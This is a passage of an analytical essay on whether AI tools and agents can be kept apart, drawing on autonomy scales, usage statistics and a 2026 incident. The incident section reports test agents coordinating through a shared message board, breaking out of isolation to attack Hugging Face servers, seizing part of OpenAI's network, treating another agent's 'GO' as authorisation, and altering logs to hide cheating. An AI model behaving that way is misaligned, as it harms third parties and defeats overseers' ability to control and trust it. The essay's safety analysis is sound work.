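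Shneiderman's division of blame for the photographs is a better guide than Maes's general rule. Users can reasonably answer for the task they set and the accounts they let an agent use, provided they had a fair chance to understand the risk. Developers should answer for how the agent interprets the task and for the limits it can break, because users can't inspect or change these. Clicking "approve" on a prompt should shift responsibility to the user only if the prompt gave them enough information to refuse sensibly. No American appeals court has yet adopted such a division for LLM agents, and the Ninth Circuit deliberately left Perplexity's tort liability for another case.

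## Does the line between tool and agent hold?

The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool because the law does not regard software as a person. The word matters more in the AI safety debate, where Karnofsky proposed tools as the safer kind of system. His case rested on the assumptions that developers can separate planning from acting, that a tool's reports are honest, and that people will find tools useful enough to do without agents. Fourteen years of evidence now bear on these assumptions.

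### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers were using finer divisions long before Karnofsky wrote. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They graded how much of the work a computer could take over. Shneiderman later objected to their scale because it implies that more automation always means less control. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

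1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person objects within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should.
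10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

Tool AI goes no higher than level four. Google Maps is at level three when it displays several routes and at level four when it highlights the best one. Systems at level six and above are clearly agents. Level five is harder to place, because the person makes the decision and the computer carries it out. A coding agent that asks before every command is officially at level five. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and for those commands the agent was effectively at level seven.

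Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the dentist example, software could read the calendar, rule out school hours and choose Wednesday, then leave the parent to make the booking. That would be tool AI with the first three functions automated.

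Sometimes a computer chooses an action and a person carries it out. In the equally familiar reverse case, such as dragging a file into a folder, the person chooses the action and the computer carries it out. Who carries out an action therefore matters less than it seems to. Safety researchers worry about systems that both choose and act, with nobody in between who could refuse.

Gathering information also makes tools harder to distinguish from agents. A language model gathers it by searching the web, opening pages and running code, all of which are actions. Karnofsky would let a tool take a few safe actions, such as web searches, so even his tool was not entirely passive.

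### One assistant in five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by what its user does. They imagine the same model, with the same software and computer, receiving the same request to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

A user who acts as an operator decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. A consultant comments on the work and states preferences but leaves the agent to do it. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read a log and switch the agent off. The middle roles can differ only slightly. For example, an agent might ask a consultant what format the final report should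 have, but show an approver a format it has already chosen.

A programmer could put one coding assistant at any of these levels by changing its settings. The levels on the 1978 scale are approximate:

| Setting | User's role | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the next few lines as the programmer types | Operator | 4 |
| Shares the work under a plan that both can change | Collaborator | 4 or 5, depending on the task |
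| Proposes a plan, then does the work and asks about preferences | Consultant | 5 for the plan, 7 for most steps |
| Works alone but stops before risky commands | Approver | 5 for risky commands, 7 for the rest |
| Works in a sandbox until it finishes, with only an off switch | Observer | 7 or higher |

By Karnofsky's definition, the assistant is a tool in the top row and an agent in the bottom row, though the model is the same in both. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a decision for the developer and doesn't follow automatically from capability.

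They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the range of things a system can do. A program that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account has high agency, even if it asks about every step and so has little autonomy. The calculator program is an agent by Karnofsky's definition but can do very little harm, while the assistant could do a great deal if its user began approving steps without reading the questions.

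Commercial products are equally hard to sort as tools or agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) treat ChatGPT as conversational and Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding and other work, as agentic, though they admit that the distinction is not absolute. In the week before June 11, 2026, ChatGPT used outside software, such as a web browser, in 21.9% of its turns, and Codex used none in 39.7% of its turns.

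### The planner and the loop

The design of LLM agents supports part of Karnofsky's first assumption, because a developer can turn an agent into a tool by removing the software that carries out the model's requests.

The same design closely resembles Tallinn's "master" program, a loop that repeatedly queries a tool for an action and carries it out. Tallinn described this as a way someone could misuse a tool, but it is now the normal way to build an agent. So planning and acting are separate, but a programmer can join them with a short piece of code.

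Usage data show how much this surrounding software matters. Anthropic (2026) compared the use of its Claude models in ordinary chat, or in a similar product for office work, with their use in Claude Code. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request. Anthropic also had a classifier rate the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and its average across all conversations was 0.37 points higher.

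Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, which could explain some of that gap. But among conversations that used the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. People also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate, so the product may not have caused the whole difference.

Developers can't fully separate the two steps without losing something. An LLM agent usually chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. In the dentist example, the £20 charge appeared only after the agent had selected Wednesday. A tool that wrote the whole plan beforehand would have missed the charge, and one that explored the booking page to find it would already have been acting.

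### Scoring the forecasts

Karnofsky made a forecast as well as a proposal. He wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Branwen later predicted that systems limited to advising people would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents.

Karnofsky's forecast looked good when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because ChatGPT answered questions on almost any subject and left people to decide what to do with the answers. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion held 11 years after the original critique, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen was winning because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

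Another participant thought both camps had missed something. In 2017, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares had illustrated how hard it is to give an AI a sensible goal with the story of a magically animated broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron. The participant expected a robot run by a language model to fill the cauldron without a flood and stop when told. A third participant warned that such a model might show only some of its actions, chosen to deceive. Both remarks have held up, since current agents understand ordinary requests well and some have altered their own records.

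In 2023 the debate could fairly have been called a draw, since the best models were very general but hardly acted. The result is clearer now. Karnofsky was right that highly capable systems could appear first as tools, and that the same planner could be used in either a tool or an agent. He was wrong to expect these systems to remain tools by default, because within about three years the leading developers were selling agents built on the same kind of model.

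Branwen was right about what developers would build and what businesses would want, but the prediction about intelligence is harder to judge. As Barak argued, models gained most of their general ability by predicting text, which requires no action. Developers then improved them through reinforcement learning, including practice at using software. Chat products and agents now often run the same models, so a person who only wants advice may get it from a model trained as an agent, a kind of tool that Karnofsky did not consider.

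### Who delegates and who asks

Johnston and colleagues measured how far Codex had replaced ChatGPT among three groups of users. They counted users, and also output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes:

| Group, mid-2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
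| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |

Among individuals, fewer than one user in a hundred used Codex, but Codex produced about a sixth of the text. If nearly all individuals used ChatGPT, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as much text on Codex as the average person did on ChatGPT. Token counts exaggerate the change, however, because agents write a great deal while they work. OpenAI notes in its report on business customers that long tasks with many steps produce more output.

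The number of users is a better measure of how many people have changed their habits, and it is rising quickly. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users in organisations who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. People also began to hand over larger jobs, and the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

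OpenAI's workers are an early test of what people do when nothing discourages them from delegating. They have no usage limits and work with people who know the product well. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, say the company is not typical but may indicate what happens elsewhere as the obstacles disappear. However, much of the work at OpenAI is programming, where people can test a result by running it. Agents may spread more slowly in jobs where the output is harder to check.

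Many people still use AI for advice. Earlier research cited by Johnston and colleagues found that nearly half of the messages people sent to ChatGPT were requests for information or advice. On Claude's website, the share of conversations in which people worked with the model instead of handing over the job rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. But Anthropic reported in January that automated use dominated where customers connected their own programs to Claude.

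Karnofsky's assumption about usefulness was therefore half right. Tools are useful enough that a great many people still choose them. But his safety case depended on people settling for tools, and those with the most experience of agents mostly have not.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though OpenAI had not told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to find a weakness in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and intended each one to work alone.

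OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Some agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They discovered that they could leave each other messages through an internal service they all used, and they found and used previously unknown flaws to get onto the internet.

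OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and made about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

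The agents already had a way to produce the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Both agree that the agents misunderstood the scoring, so the operation could not have improved their results. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

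Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Others hesitated and then joined. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and stopped, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on. An approval step is supposed to give a person the chance to say no, but this agent paused for approval and accepted it from another agent that had no authority to give it.

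This is strong evidence that acting adds danger. A tool with the same impossible task might have invented a solution or written a plan for attacking Hugging Face. Somebody at OpenAI would then have had to read the plan and carry it out step by step against another company. The agents posted messages faster than anyone could have read them.

The incident also weakens one of the better defences against careless delegation, which is to limit what an agent can access when the user can't supervise it. That limit is only as good as the software that enforces it, and these agents got through a barrier that OpenAI had tested.

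OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. In a later experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so most people's agents are much safer than these were. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can still face some risk. People also missed warnings. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know what this meant.

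METR's researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. The researchers say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

### Bengio on trained goals, and what they do to advice

Two months after the attack, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that such behaviour follows from how developers train the models. As in his case for Scientist AI, he blames both the imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning, which now rewards models for completing tasks with software as well as for pleasing human raters. The resulting system behaves as if it were still seeking rewards. Bengio says that this describes what the system does, and that his argument does not require it to have feelings or human intentions.

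On this account, agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate. Agents also have reason to gain access and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bengio expects the problem to get worse as models improve, since a more capable system is better at finding ways to get what its training rewarded.

OpenAI's investigation partly supports Bengio. During training that contributed to the main model in the attack, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common and sometimes earned rewards. But some agents refused to join, and METR found that others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that sought only its own reward would have done neither. Bengio's account allows for this, because imitation also gives a model goals that nobody chose, but an explanation that can cover both selfish and unselfish behaviour is hard to test. The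 large effect of ChatGPT's ordinary instructions also suggests that these goals are not fixed.

Bengio's explanation raises a concern about tools too. If a model's goals come from training, they remain even when a developer takes away its ability to act. Bengio's example is flattery, which a model can learn from human ratings without ever running a command.

Karnofsky's assumption that a tool would be honest has held up worse than his others. He argued that a tool has nothing to gain from a misleading report, which was reasonable for software that calculated a route and displayed it. But developers train a chatbot by rewarding the reports themselves, so it can learn to produce whatever earns a good rating, even if it is misleading.

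Agents' own records are not fully reliable either. Agents in the ExploitGym test studied how to change the logs of their actions to hide their cheating from the scoring program. METR found that about 7% of the records it checked contained false entries, all of them small.

Developers can often read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI thinks its current system for monitoring this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had improved the system using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

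### Can rules or restraint hold the line?

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after a significant change, such as giving the agent access to a database. The body would test how much help the agent needs to reach a pass mark. The result could mislead, because an incompetent agent may need so much help that it gets a low grade for autonomy, even if its developer designed it to work alone.

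Certificates would not remove the uncertainty about approval. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one click from its user is about as risky as one that needs no click. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to grade the agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. An organisation that followed it would have to grade the coding assistant in the table by the most permissive setting its staff could choose.

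Some developers have shown restraint voluntarily. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic had also slowed down for a time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Senior staff at both companies signed an open letter about pacing development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders among the signatories.

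One company can do little about the pace of the whole industry. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore recommends that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with effective checks that all have stopped.

A pause can still help the company that takes it. OpenAI used its pause to strengthen the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work, which could prevent another accident there even if its competitors don't pause.

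But pauses would not keep AI in an advisory role. They would only delay stronger models, and the models that Anthropic and OpenAI already sell can act. A company that gave up agents altogether would lose more than it would in a pause, because it would have nothing to offer the customers who now delegate most of their work.

Governments could apply the same rule to every company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A rule against agents would be harder to enforce than a slower schedule. Inspectors could look for the enormous amount of computing needed to train a leading model, but a customer could turn the finished model into an agent with a few passwords and a program that runs it in a loop, without telling the developer.

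Defenders of tool AI can fairly answer that the success of agents is evidence of commercial pressure and doesn't make tools unsafe. Branwen predicted what people would buy, and they may buy a product because it is faster even when it is more dangerous. The worst incident of 2026 supports the defenders, since every harmful step required an agent to do something a tool could not have done. It also happened at a company under pressure to learn quickly what its next model could do.

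Their reply is weaker against Bengio's explanation, because a system can flatter people and give false reports without being able to act. A defender would have to show that developers can train an honest tool, which LawZero is attempting. Making the reply also means giving up Karnofsky's 2012 claim that people would get tools unless somebody made a special effort to build an agent, since it now takes deliberate work to keep a tool from becoming one.
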